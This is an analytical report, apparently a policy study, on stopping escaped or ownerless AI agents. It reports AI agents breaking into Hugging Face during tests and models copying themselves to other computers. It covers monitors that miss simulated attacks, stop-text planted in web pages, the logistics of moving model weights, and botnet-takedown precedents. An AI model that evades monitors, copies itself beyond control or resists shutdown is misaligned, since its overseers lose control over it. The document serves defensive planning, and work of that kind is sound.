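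The guidance also covers only control incidents, which it defines as those in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversary told it to take. This definition includes an escaped system but excludes one that a criminal directs. It also excludes an agent that an outsider has tricked with hidden instructions, because the agencies count its actions as instructed. If a system has no owner, there may be nobody left to follow the practices.

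Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the NIST guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This criticism seems partly unfair, since companies that follow the guidance would take reports from outsiders and coordinate with those affected. But a victim has to know which company to call, and in July Hugging Face did not know. The guidance is also voluntary, so it gives victims no power to make a company switch anything off.

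The government also has not settled its own division of labour. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting with more than 400 participants. NIST's follow-up plans include updating its general incident-response guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, organisations that deploy models, and users.

### Emergency brakes inside the companies

OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that an AI monitor would read the agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent appeared to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", so that a shutdown would no longer have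 to wait for a person.

The 30-minute rule limits how long hesitation can delay a pause. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. The rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about five hours earlier. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

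The alert of 27 June is less reassuring, because staff found its cause and let the test continue. They might have done the same under the new rule if they considered an alarm false once they knew its cause. The rule works only if a "false" alarm means that the agent did nothing dangerous, not merely that someone recognises the agent. The monitor also depends on the agents writing down their reasoning completely and honestly.

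An automatic shutdown can't act on an attack that the monitor misses, and Anthropic has published figures on how often such monitoring fails. In tests for a model released earlier in 2026, its researchers wrote 40 simulated attacks and tested the monitor on each one ten times. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, caught 12 on only some runs, and never caught the other 20. The researchers designed these attacks for the test, so everyday misbehaviour may be easier to spot. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

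MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that stops AI agents by blocking the credentials they need. A customer can halt one request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on its account. This should work well for agents that a company runs itself, but the product cannot block credentials stolen from somebody else.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a more far-reaching proposal for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. An authority could then cut off a model's computing power wherever it was running. The countries with access to such chips would have to agree to include the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones, and older chips would still work without it.

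### Text that tells an agent to stop

All these ways to stop an agent require access to the model, its machines or its accounts. A victim usually has none of these, but the attacking agent reads the victim's web pages and files. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested whether text in such pages and files can make the agent stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, uses the same weakness that criminals exploit when they hide instructions in a web page to hijack someone's AI assistant.

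The researchers gave agents 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of task, such as collecting personal data or scanning a website for weaknesses. They ran the agents on copies of ordinary websites and put the stopping text on the second page that each agent opened. They compared four kinds of text:

- a direct command to stop
- a string of characters that a computer search had optimised to trigger a refusal
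- a legal notice citing computer misuse laws
- AutoGuard, a hidden passage chosen by a learning algorithm to lead the agent to conclude for itself that its task was wrong

Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6. One version could interpret images, and another had instructions to ignore any such text. The researchers also tested a model with its safety training removed.

An agent might refuse the task before seeing the text, stop as soon as it sees the text, stop partway through, or never stop. The researchers' main score excludes agents that refused beforehand, because the text didn't cause those refusals. For example, if 20 out of 100 agents refuse at the start, 60 stop on seeing the text, 5 stop partway and 15 finish the task, the raw success rate is 60 percent. But only 80 agents saw the text, so the main score is 60 ÷ 80 = 75 percent.

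The text stopped some agents, but not reliably, and success varied greatly with the underlying model. The optimised string did not work as well on models other than the one it was built on. The researchers also gave agents 250 harmless tasks on the same sites, and every kind of text disrupted some of them. The direct command stopped harmless agents as readily as malicious ones. An agency that put such text on popular websites would therefore interrupt a good deal of legitimate work, perhaps including that of AI agents helping with the defence.

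The test conditions also favoured the defenders, because every agent that didn't refuse at the start saw the text. A real attacker might never open the page, or might use a tool that strips out the text, so Lee and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit. An operator could also restart an agent each time it stopped. As with honeypots, the training that protects users from hidden instructions probably weakens this kind of switch.

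The more agents there are, the harder it is to stop them all. If a text had a 99 percent chance of stopping each agent, and each responded independently, 7 out of 700 would be expected to carry on, and the chance of stopping all 700 would be under one in a thousand (0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009). Copies of one model tend to react alike, so in practice nearly all might stop, or nearly none.

Text meant to stop an agent is still worth trying on a network that is already under attack. The victim can add it to its own servers within minutes, without anyone's help, and if an agent stops for an hour, the cloud company has an hour to find it. The victim should keep cutting access in the meantime, in case the next agent ignores the text.

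### Whether ordinary controls are enough

Many security specialists think defenders already have most of what they need. Johnson (2026) collects several of their arguments in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, says companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour, though doing so sacrifices some speed and capability. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent intrusions seriously but objects to people using them "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments."

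Government advice mostly agrees. In April the NSA (2026) and Australian, British and other agencies issued guidance that treats the security of AI agents as part of established cybersecurity. CISA's November alert is better evidence because it draws on numerous intrusions the agency had responded to, in which attackers used AI frameworks against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA found that the frameworks made attackers faster and let them try more targets and routes, but the techniques and weaknesses were familiar. It recommends standard remedies, such as prompt patching, stronger log-ins and divided networks. However, people directed those attacks, so the alert shows little about a system that has escaped or has no owner.

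Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, takes the opposite view. He told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a leading model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might assemble a network of hijacked machines capable of "taking over the entire internet". If either is right, closing an account or a data centre would stop only some of the copies. In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that AI models had copied themselves to other computers in tests.

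Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, says the leading models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers", which are found almost only in data centres. He says there is zero chance of Anthropic's best models escaping to run elsewhere. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, calls Amodei's warning "not a credible warning" because Amodei doesn't explain how the machines would be hijacked, how the network would last, or how it would escape the police.

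Tait is right about thousands of home computers, but an estimate of zero is too low, because anyone with a payment card can rent a machine in a data centre. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. A single server with eight of the largest AI processors sold in 2025 has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold them. Sending the file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours, and a system that used a public model could instead download it at the destination. Copies of large models are therefore possible, but each needs an expensive server whose owner can switch it off.

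Martin's objection is also fair. Amodei's network could consist of small programs on hijacked machines that send requests to a model running elsewhere. Defenders could then stop the network by cutting off its access to that model, unless the system had its own copy or a supply of stolen accounts.

The July intrusion supports both sides. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws, so patching alone would not have stopped them. But established controls raised alarms at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the people who should have acted on them either judged them harmless or weren't looking. Woodward and Rogoyski, who attribute much of the near-term danger to how companies deploy and contain their models, could cite these events too. The controls might have been enough if they had been used well, but two very capable companies failed to do so, which leaves some doubt about whether a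 small water utility could.

Defenders can contain a system that has no single off switch if they find and stop its copies fast enough. Suppose each copy starts *g* new ones a day, and defenders then find and stop a share *r* of all copies. The number of copies changes each day by a factor of (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*), so it falls when *r* is greater than *g* ÷ (1 + *g*). If the system doubles daily (*g* = 1), defenders have to stop more than half of all copies each day to reduce the number. If each copy needs a week to set up another (*g* = 1/7), they have to stop more than one in eight.

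The calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, though the last few are usually the hardest. It still suggests that defenders gain as much from slowing the copying as from speeding up the search. A large model can copy itself only as fast as it can get suitable servers. A cloud company could therefore determine whether the system spreads or dies out by checking new customers properly, or by noticing a terabyte-sized transfer to a machine rented that morning.

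## How well past state takedowns have lasted

Botnets are the closest thing to a spreading AI system that states have repeatedly fought. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that take orders from an attacker, usually without their owners noticing. Police, cyber agencies and companies have broken up dozens of botnets, with mixed results. Some were working again within weeks, and one that police seemed to have destroyed came back after ten months.

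### How a takedown works

Investigators start by mapping the network. They run a captured copy of the malware on a test machine, note which servers it contacts, and ask hosting companies what else connects to those servers. This can be slow. According to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), the company's investigators spent years cataloguing the servers of TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to deliver ransomware.

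Next, they cut the attacker off from the infected machines, or bots. A hosting company can unplug the command servers, or police can take over the domain names so that the bots contact a server the police control, called a sinkhole. Both methods leave the machines infected.

The police can often use that server to send a removal instruction. Much malware has a built-in command for updating or deleting itself, and may accept that command from whoever controls the server. In the United States, the FBI needs a court's permission to do this. Agencies test the instruction beforehand, because a faulty one could break thousands of routers at once.

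Finally, someone has to warn the owners. An agency may have only their internet addresses, so it asks internet providers to contact their customers. The owners may then have to install a patch, change passwords or replace an old router.

### Eight operations

| Operation | Machines | Method | From discovery to action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, autumn 2020 | 1 to 3 million | Sent bots a dead-end address; disabled servers | 4 years from first sighting | Working again within weeks |
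| Emotet, January 2021 | 1.6 million | Took about 700 servers offline; sent a removal update | More than 3 years from the FBI's first involvement | Back after 10 months |
| Exchange email servers, April 2021 | Hundreds in the US | Deleted the attackers' back doors | Under 6 weeks from public disclosure | Unpatched servers stayed open to new break-ins |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Over 700,000 | Redirected bots to FBI servers; sent an uninstaller | About 15 years from first sighting | Small new campaign within 4 months |
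| Volt Typhoon's routers, December 2023 | Hundreds in the US | Deleted the malware; blocked contact with its controllers | 7 months from a public warning about the hackers | Main network fell silent; a sister network regrew |
| Flax Typhoon's network, September 2024 | Over 200,000 | Took over the servers; sent a disabling command | 14 months | Operators abandoned it |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 in the US | Sent a self-delete command from a captured address | 11 months from the capture | No known return of this version |
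| Sality, August 2026 | Over 15,000 | Emptied the bots' lists of contacts | 23 years from first sighting, 9 from the start of police work | Cut off, but the malware is still installed |

The machine counts measure different things. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) gives the Emotet figure as a total for about nine and a half months, while the Sality figure describes the network just before the operation. Sality was once much larger, with up to a million machines at its peak and more than 11 million addresses over its lifetime, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet*. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, counts those addresses as 11 million devices, which is probably too many because one laptop can use dozens of addresses.

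Other operations in 2026 reached more machines than the one against Sality. Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026) reports that the Dutch authorities took down a botnet of that size in May. That botnet ran from 200 servers, which a hosting company could take offline. Sality had no central server, so it is the better precedent for an AI system that has many copies and can't be shut down from one place.

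### Why some networks came back

TrickBot's operators recovered because they still had other ways to reach their bots. Chesney (2020), in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot*, describes how someone sent the bots a new settings file on 22 September 2020, and again on 1 October. The file gave the command server's address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself, so each bot that received it tried to contact itself instead of the server. Four unnamed American officials told *The Washington Post* that US Cyber Command was responsible. The command declined to comment. Some bots never received the file, and the network had a backup channel. By 12 October, the network seemed to be running almost normally.

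Microsoft then obtained court orders against TrickBot's servers. It identified 69 and disabled 62 of them. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. By 18 October Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94 percent. Microsoft could shut down a new server less than three hours after spotting it, and one hosting company acted within six minutes. But the criminals were still free, and SecurityWeek reports that within weeks they had updated the malware to resist another takedown. *TrickBot Malware* (March 2021), a joint warning by CISA and the FBI, described a significant increase in phishing emails that delivered the malware.

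The operation may still have achieved its main purpose. CyberScoop reported that Cyber Command meant only to disrupt TrickBot temporarily before the US presidential election. An agency fighting an AI system might also settle for disrupting the system for a few weeks if it needed that time to protect hospitals or find the operator.

Police reached much more of Emotet's network at once. In January 2021 they took about 700 command servers offline, and Dutch police servers began sending infected machines a clean-up update, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). The update removed the malware that April. In November, researchers saw TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. A researcher quoted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, said Emotet's makers had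 kept the software for building it. The new network had servers in November but did not start gaining many bots until January 2022, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux*.

Ukrainian police had raided an apartment during the Emotet operation, but evidently enough of the gang remained free to rebuild. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told the reporter Lyngaas that success often depends more on detaining the main people for a long time than on seizing servers. The Qakbot case supports his view. The FBI's servers sent an uninstaller to the infected computers, and prosecutors seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. By December Microsoft had seen a new Qakbot campaign. In 2025 prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov with leading the group and moved to keep more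 than $24 million seized from him, according to the Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*. They allege that he kept attacking companies by other means after losing the botnet. Gallyamov is from Moscow, and Russia does not extradite its citizens.

Removing the malware also does little if the attacker can get back in the same way. In early 2021 hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which runs many organisations' email, to leave back doors on thousands of servers. Microsoft released patches on 2 March. On 9 April a Texas court let the FBI remove the remaining back doors on American servers by sending each one a command to delete itself. The FBI did not install the patches or look for other malware, so a server whose owner had not patched it could be hacked again through the same flaws.

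Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, hid its attacks on American infrastructure by sending them through old routers that their makers no longer patched. In December 2023, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of these routers and blocked them from contacting the malware's controllers. But restarting a router undoes the block and leaves the device open to reinfection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Owners who had never heard of the operation might well restart theirs when their internet was slow, so the lasting remedy was to buy a new router.

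The hackers also fought back. *KV-botnet*, an account by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, describes how their server contacted 3,045 devices over four days, starting two days after a judge signed the first warrant. They worked for eight hours straight on the first day and nearly ten on the second. Their targets included about a third of the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Lumen blocked traffic to their old servers and then to their backup servers, and by the end of January 2024 it could find no working command server for the main network.

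A sister network that the same operators used to find targets, called JDY by Black Lotus Labs, fell from about 1,500 devices to 650. Black Lotus Labs reports that by 2026 it was back above 1,500 and included many more kinds of device. SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet’s restoration underway* recounts a 2024 report by the security company SecurityScorecard that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding its main network, but Black Lotus Labs considers that network largely defunct. The two companies may have been watching the same recovery, because the name SecurityScorecard reported, JDYFJ, closely resembles JDY.

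The operators of the Flax Typhoon botnet fought back against an FBI takedown in September 2024 but failed to save their network. A Beijing company ran this network of hijacked cameras, routers and storage devices for Chinese state hackers. During the takedown, someone flooded the FBI's servers with traffic to stop the clean-up, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. The operators also tried to move their bots to new servers. The Record reports that, according to FBI director Christopher Wray, the bureau found those servers within hours, and the operators then destroyed them and gave up. The FBI was better placed than Microsoft had been against TrickBot because it had taken control of the attackers' own infrastructure and could send commands through it. Microsoft had to get servers disabled at one hosting company after another.

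These cases suggest that disrupting all of a network at once keeps it down for months, and that keeping it down longer usually requires arrests, a fix for the weakness it exploited, or a decision by its operators to stop. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of these causes. Most of the figures also come from the agencies and companies that ran the operations, which have little reason to announce one that failed.

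### The arithmetic of return

If a takedown cleans 95 percent of a network of 10,000 machines and the remaining 500 double every week, the network will be back to its old size in about 4.3 weeks (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3). Cleaning 99 percent would leave 100 machines, and the network would take about 6.6 weeks to return, only 2.3 weeks longer.

To do better, agencies have to repeat the clean-up and remove machines faster than the network adds them. If the network grows by a factor of *m* between clean-ups and each clean-up removes a share *r* of the machines, the network shrinks only when *m*(1 − *r*) is less than 1. The condition for daily searches in the previous section is a special case.

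With weekly doubling and a clean-up every four weeks, *m* is 16, so each clean-up has to remove more than 93.75 percent. Removing 95 percent would be enough, but it would take 28 more rounds, or over two years, before a clean-up left fewer than one machine on average. If defenders removed 95 percent every week instead, they would reach that point in three more weeks (500 → 50 → 5 → 0.5). An agency should therefore value being able to repeat an operation quickly much more than a slightly more thorough first attempt.

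The calculation assumes that every machine is equally easy to clean on every attempt. In practice, the machines still infected after the first attempt tend to be ones the method can't reach, such as those behind a firewall or switched off, so repeating it may clean far fewer than 95 percent of them.

Real networks have also grown at very uneven rates. Volt Typhoon's sister network took roughly two years to double, perhaps because its operators didn't want more devices. Volt Typhoon's main network normally gained a little over 100 devices a month, but its operators targeted 3,045 devices in four days after the FBI began removing their malware. Many of those attempts presumably failed, but an agency that planned a clean-up around the normal growth rate would have been badly unprepared.

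### How far the comparison holds

An AI system that copied a large model to each new machine would be easier to search for than a botnet. Flax Typhoon's network ran on home routers and cameras, which could not hold such a model. Each copy would need an expensive server, so investigators could go to cloud companies instead of trying to contact 200,000 households. They would lose much of this advantage if the system ran only small programs on hijacked devices and used a model hosted elsewhere.

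The comparison with an autonomous AI system is weakest where a takedown depends on the malware staying the same, as the operation against Sality did. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that each Sality bot kept a list of other infected machines and checked every 40 minutes whether they still answered. It accepted any machine that gave the right reply, without checking who had sent it. CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and European police, used these checks to replace the real contacts with its own sinkholes. Bots behind firewalls, which CrowdStrike could not contact directly, lost their lists when they next called a sinkhole. The operator could not fix the weakness because the malware had no means of updating the way it communicated.

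An AI agent that found all its contacts missing could rewrite the faulty program itself, or stop communicating and carry on alone. Removal commands would also be harder to test. The FBI could try its commands on the relevant router models and expect the same result on all routers of those models, but two copies of an AI agent may have installed themselves quite differently.

The people who run botnets adapt, as TrickBot's operators did. But there were few of them, and the bots could not find a replacement for a lost server on their own. If every copy of an AI system has its own model, every copy can look for a replacement at the same time. Agencies have fought adaptive opponents and large numbers of machines, but no published operation has dealt with thousands of machines that adapted independently.

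Speed would also be a problem. Agencies respond within hours once they know a network well, but reaching that point has taken them months or years. Black Lotus Labs identified Flax Typhoon's network 14 months before the takedown. The FBI and its partners removed Gootloader, which criminals used to break into computers and sell the access, from more than 100 servers in November 2026, about eight years after it first appeared (U.S. Department of Justice, *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026). States have also treated takedowns as part of a long contest. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes a cycle in which the United States disrupts Chinese networks and China rebuilds them. Many victims could tolerate that cycle because the networks mostly spied or scanned, but they could not if the attacker were shutting down hospitals.

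PlugX is the nearest precedent for a system with no owner. Chinese state hackers had apparently abandoned one version of this spying program, but it kept spreading through USB sticks, and infected machines kept contacting an address that no longer responded. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7, and tens of thousands of machines contacted it each day. French police and the FBI later used it to send the malware's own self-delete command, and nobody tried to stop them. An ownerless AI system would also have no gang to rebuild it, but it might stop contacting an address that didn't respond.

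### Checking that no copy is left

Investigators can only infer that no copy remains by searching for one and not finding it. This is good evidence if the search would probably have found any remaining copy.

After a botnet takedown, investigators count the machines that still contact the sinkhole. CrowdStrike can now watch the number of Sality infections fall as owners clean their computers. But the count misses any machine that is switched off or offline. The PlugX delete command likewise could not reach an infected USB stick that wasn't plugged into a computer.

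An AI system might not contact any fixed address, so investigators would have to combine several searches. They could inspect every machine the system is known to have used, including its backups. Cloud companies could look for the model weights on their customers' disks and for unexplained use of AI processors, and model providers could search their request logs. Defenders could also cancel the credentials the system had stolen and set an alarm for any attempt to use them, since even one attempt would show that a person or a copy of the system still had them.

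Two separate searches can be used to estimate how many copies both have missed. Suppose one team finds 80 copies and another finds 60, including 48 that the first team also found. The second team found 48 of the first team's 80, or 60 percent. If its 60 copies are also 60 percent of all copies, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 92 different copies between them, so about 8 are still missing. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for both teams to find, which is likely when both rely on the same cloud companies' records.

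Investigators can also wait for signs of a surviving copy. If a copy has a 5 percent chance each day of doing something defenders would notice, the chance that it stays unnoticed for 90 days is about 1 percent (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01). If investigators initially thought it equally likely that one copy or none had survived, then after 90 days without such signs they could put the chance of a survivor at about 1 percent too.

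A dormant copy would undermine this reasoning. If there is a 20 percent chance that a surviving copy is dormant, perhaps because it is in a backup, then 90 quiet days reduce the chance of a survivor only to about 17 percent, and waiting another year hardly changes it. To reduce it further, someone has to inspect the backups and disks where a dormant copy might be.

Emotet came back because its makers still had the software to build it. An inspection of every infected machine in the summer of 2021 would have found nothing wrong and would not have prevented its return. For an AI system, the equivalent of that software is the model weights and the program that turns them into an agent. The developer of a private model may be able to account for every copy. But if the weights are public, thousands of people have them legitimately, and an agency could at most establish that nobody is running them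 as part of the attack.

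## Deciding in hours, before the source is known

The FBI was quick for such an operation when it removed the back doors from Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States, but it still acted more than five weeks after Microsoft released its patches. An autonomous AI system could take over a hospital group's network in one night. Defenders would have to choose their first steps on a few hours' evidence, when they might know which machines were behaving abnormally but not whose system was causing it.

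### Five stages of a response

The time between an intruder's entry and the defenders' first useful action has five parts. Defenders *detect* the attack when somebody reads an alert. They *diagnose* it by working out whether the alert reflects an attack, a fault or a test, and which machines and accounts are involved. They *decide* what to do. Somebody with the necessary power *authorises* the measure, which may require reaching a chief executive or a supplier's lawyer outside working hours. Then they *act*, for instance by disconnecting a server. Whether this is fast enough depends on how much the attacker can do in the meantime.

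### How fast attacks move

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within about ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic clogged networks so badly that many of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working.

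The Slammer worm spread within ten minutes, too fast for any committee to meet. A Microsoft patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months. Network operators later relieved the congestion by blocking the port Slammer used, which did not require knowing who had written it. Nobody has publicly identified the author since.

Intruders who want to steal something move more slowly than Slammer. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first entry to the move onto a second machine. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes, down from about 48 minutes the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes one intrusion in which the attackers began copying data within four minutes of getting in. These figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike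 observed, and the company sells protection against them.

ARTEX, a free program released in the summer of 2026, gives a better idea of the pace of AI agents. According to the FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026), the user states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents turns it into commands, looks for weaknesses and breaks in. ARTEX has no model of its own, so it sends requests to outside models, most often cheap Chinese ones from the DeepSeek Flash family.

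The FBI warned that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. That time is longer than CrowdStrike's 29 minutes because it covers more of the attack, from before entry to near-control of the network. The FBI took the figure from outside research and did not say how typical it was.

Attackers used ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks, to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also used it to access the systems of more than 2,250 organisations through a cloud backup service. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both criminals and states have used it. The developer, who said it was for authorised security tests, withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. A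 month later, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which ought to make it easy to notice, but the FBI warns that attackers may finish before defenders can coordinate a response.

### One night at a hospital group

Suppose an AI system gets into a hospital group's network at 02:00 on a Saturday. It starts copying files at 02:04, reaches a second machine at 02:29 and has administrator access by 05:00. The attack times follow the published figures, but the response times in the table are assumptions.

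| Stage | No preparation | On-call staff with permission in advance | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Diagnose | 3 hours | 10 minutes | None |
| Decide | 2 hours | 3 minutes | None |
| Authorise | 1 hour 30 minutes | None | None |
| Act | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| **Total** | **11 hours** | **20 minutes** | **15 seconds** |

Without preparation, the hospitals first cut off the intruder at 13:00, eight hours after it gained administrator privileges. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, it would have taken about 1,800 actions by then. On-call staff would cut it off at 02:20, before it spread to a second machine but 16 minutes after it began sending files out. Only the automatic rule would be fast enough against an intruder that spread in 27 seconds.

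The unprepared hospitals lose most of their time before anyone makes a decision. Arranging every permission in advance would alone save them an hour and a half, moving the first cut to 11:30. Faster tools for disconnecting machines would save half an hour at most. A hospital group that can afford only one improvement should probably pay someone to watch the alerts at night. Hugging Face also lost time on overnight alerts in July.

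A national agency starts later still, because it usually has to wait for a victim to report. The FBI has tried to shorten that wait. On 1 December its director promoted Countershift, a six-step approach intended to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions more simply (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

### Whether a response has to wait for attribution

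Someone could object that this speed is useless to a government, because its response has to be lawful and proportionate, and that depends on who is responsible for the attack. Finding out takes days or longer, but the harm comes within hours, so the government would respond either too late or without good grounds.

The claims about timing are mostly right. In the hypothetical trace through three countries, even investigators with intelligence access needed more than four days to find one machine, and they did not know who was using it. There are exceptions, such as when an owner immediately recognises its escaped system, but agencies cannot count on them.

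The objection rests on the mistaken assumption that every response is an act against somebody. A state that takes countermeasures against another state, meaning acts that would otherwise break international law, must show that the other state is responsible for a wrong. But a hospital that cancels a stolen password has done nothing to any state, wherever the thief is.

| Measure | What defenders need to know first | What happens if they are wrong |
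|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw | That the flaw exists | Some downtime |
| Revoke a credential | Which one the intruder has | An employee or automated job loses access |
| Isolate a machine | Which machine is misbehaving | Its service stops for a while |
| Block an address | That the attack is using it now | Other users of the address lose contact |
| Disable a server abroad | What it does, who else depends on it and where it is | A bystander loses a service and its government objects |
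| Impose sanctions | Who the operator or sponsoring state is | The wrong people suffer and later accusations carry less weight |
| Retaliate against a state | That the state is responsible, with high confidence | A conflict with a country that did nothing |

The first four measures require defenders to know at most which machine, account or address is involved. Agencies already recommend such steps without naming an attacker. On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advised organisations to revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected systems. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau had not identified those responsible or announced any arrests.

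Disabling a server abroad is harder to classify. Technically, an agency only has to know that it has found the right machine. But the other country may regard the operation as an attack on itself, so the agency needs a stronger justification than it would at home. It can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the hosting company to disconnect the server.

The objection still partly holds for the more disruptive defensive measures. A minister deciding whether to disconnect a region's hospitals for three days will reasonably want to know whether the attacker is a criminal, who might take a ransom and leave, or a system that nobody controls. Isolating machines also leaves the attacker free to move on to other victims. Attribution can wait during the first few hours, but it soon affects how far the response should go.

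### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The fullest public rehearsal of this problem is a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour run simulated a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials advise the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only in the fourth run were all the players officials.

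The first turn opens after a large cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The government is struggling to identify who is behind them. The second turn is set a week later, when the government has confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are beyond anyone's control, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives.

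The players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI system that nobody controlled, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players recognised that these plans were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

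Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favour more aggressive responses and more disruptive precautions. This is dangerous because leaders know least about the attacker and any further attacks in the first few hours.

The players looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures don't require attribution, but officials could still regret some of them. For example, isolating a data centre by mistake could stop hundreds of public services.

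Many players thought that the country's existing capabilities were insufficient for the attack in the first turn, and that an effective response to the agents in the second might be nearly impossible. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI systems, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The complete list of capabilities they wanted was longer:

- a way to shut down selected robots, vehicles and control systems, together with the companies that make and run them
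- rapid analysis of an AI model, including who owns it and whether its attack was an accident
- options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis
- a means of counterattacking the AI agents
- communications that the agents could not have compromised
- backups for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China for discussing an AI system out of control

They also asked for five written plans, covering messages to the public, rapid diplomacy, the shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, continued AI research during an attack, and rules of engagement for an unfamiliar kind of opponent. The players in two runs could not agree on what civilians should do. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

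The exercise doesn't prove that attribution matters as much as the players thought. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked whom to hold responsible, so the question was bound to dominate the discussion. They then supplied a firm answer after a week, though real analysts might have only moderate confidence by then. The exercise also didn't test whether the capabilities on the list would have helped. But the design didn't require the players' preferred responses to conflict so sharply. A wrong guess in such a crisis could make an enemy of a government whose help the United States urgently needed.

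### When delay is the aim

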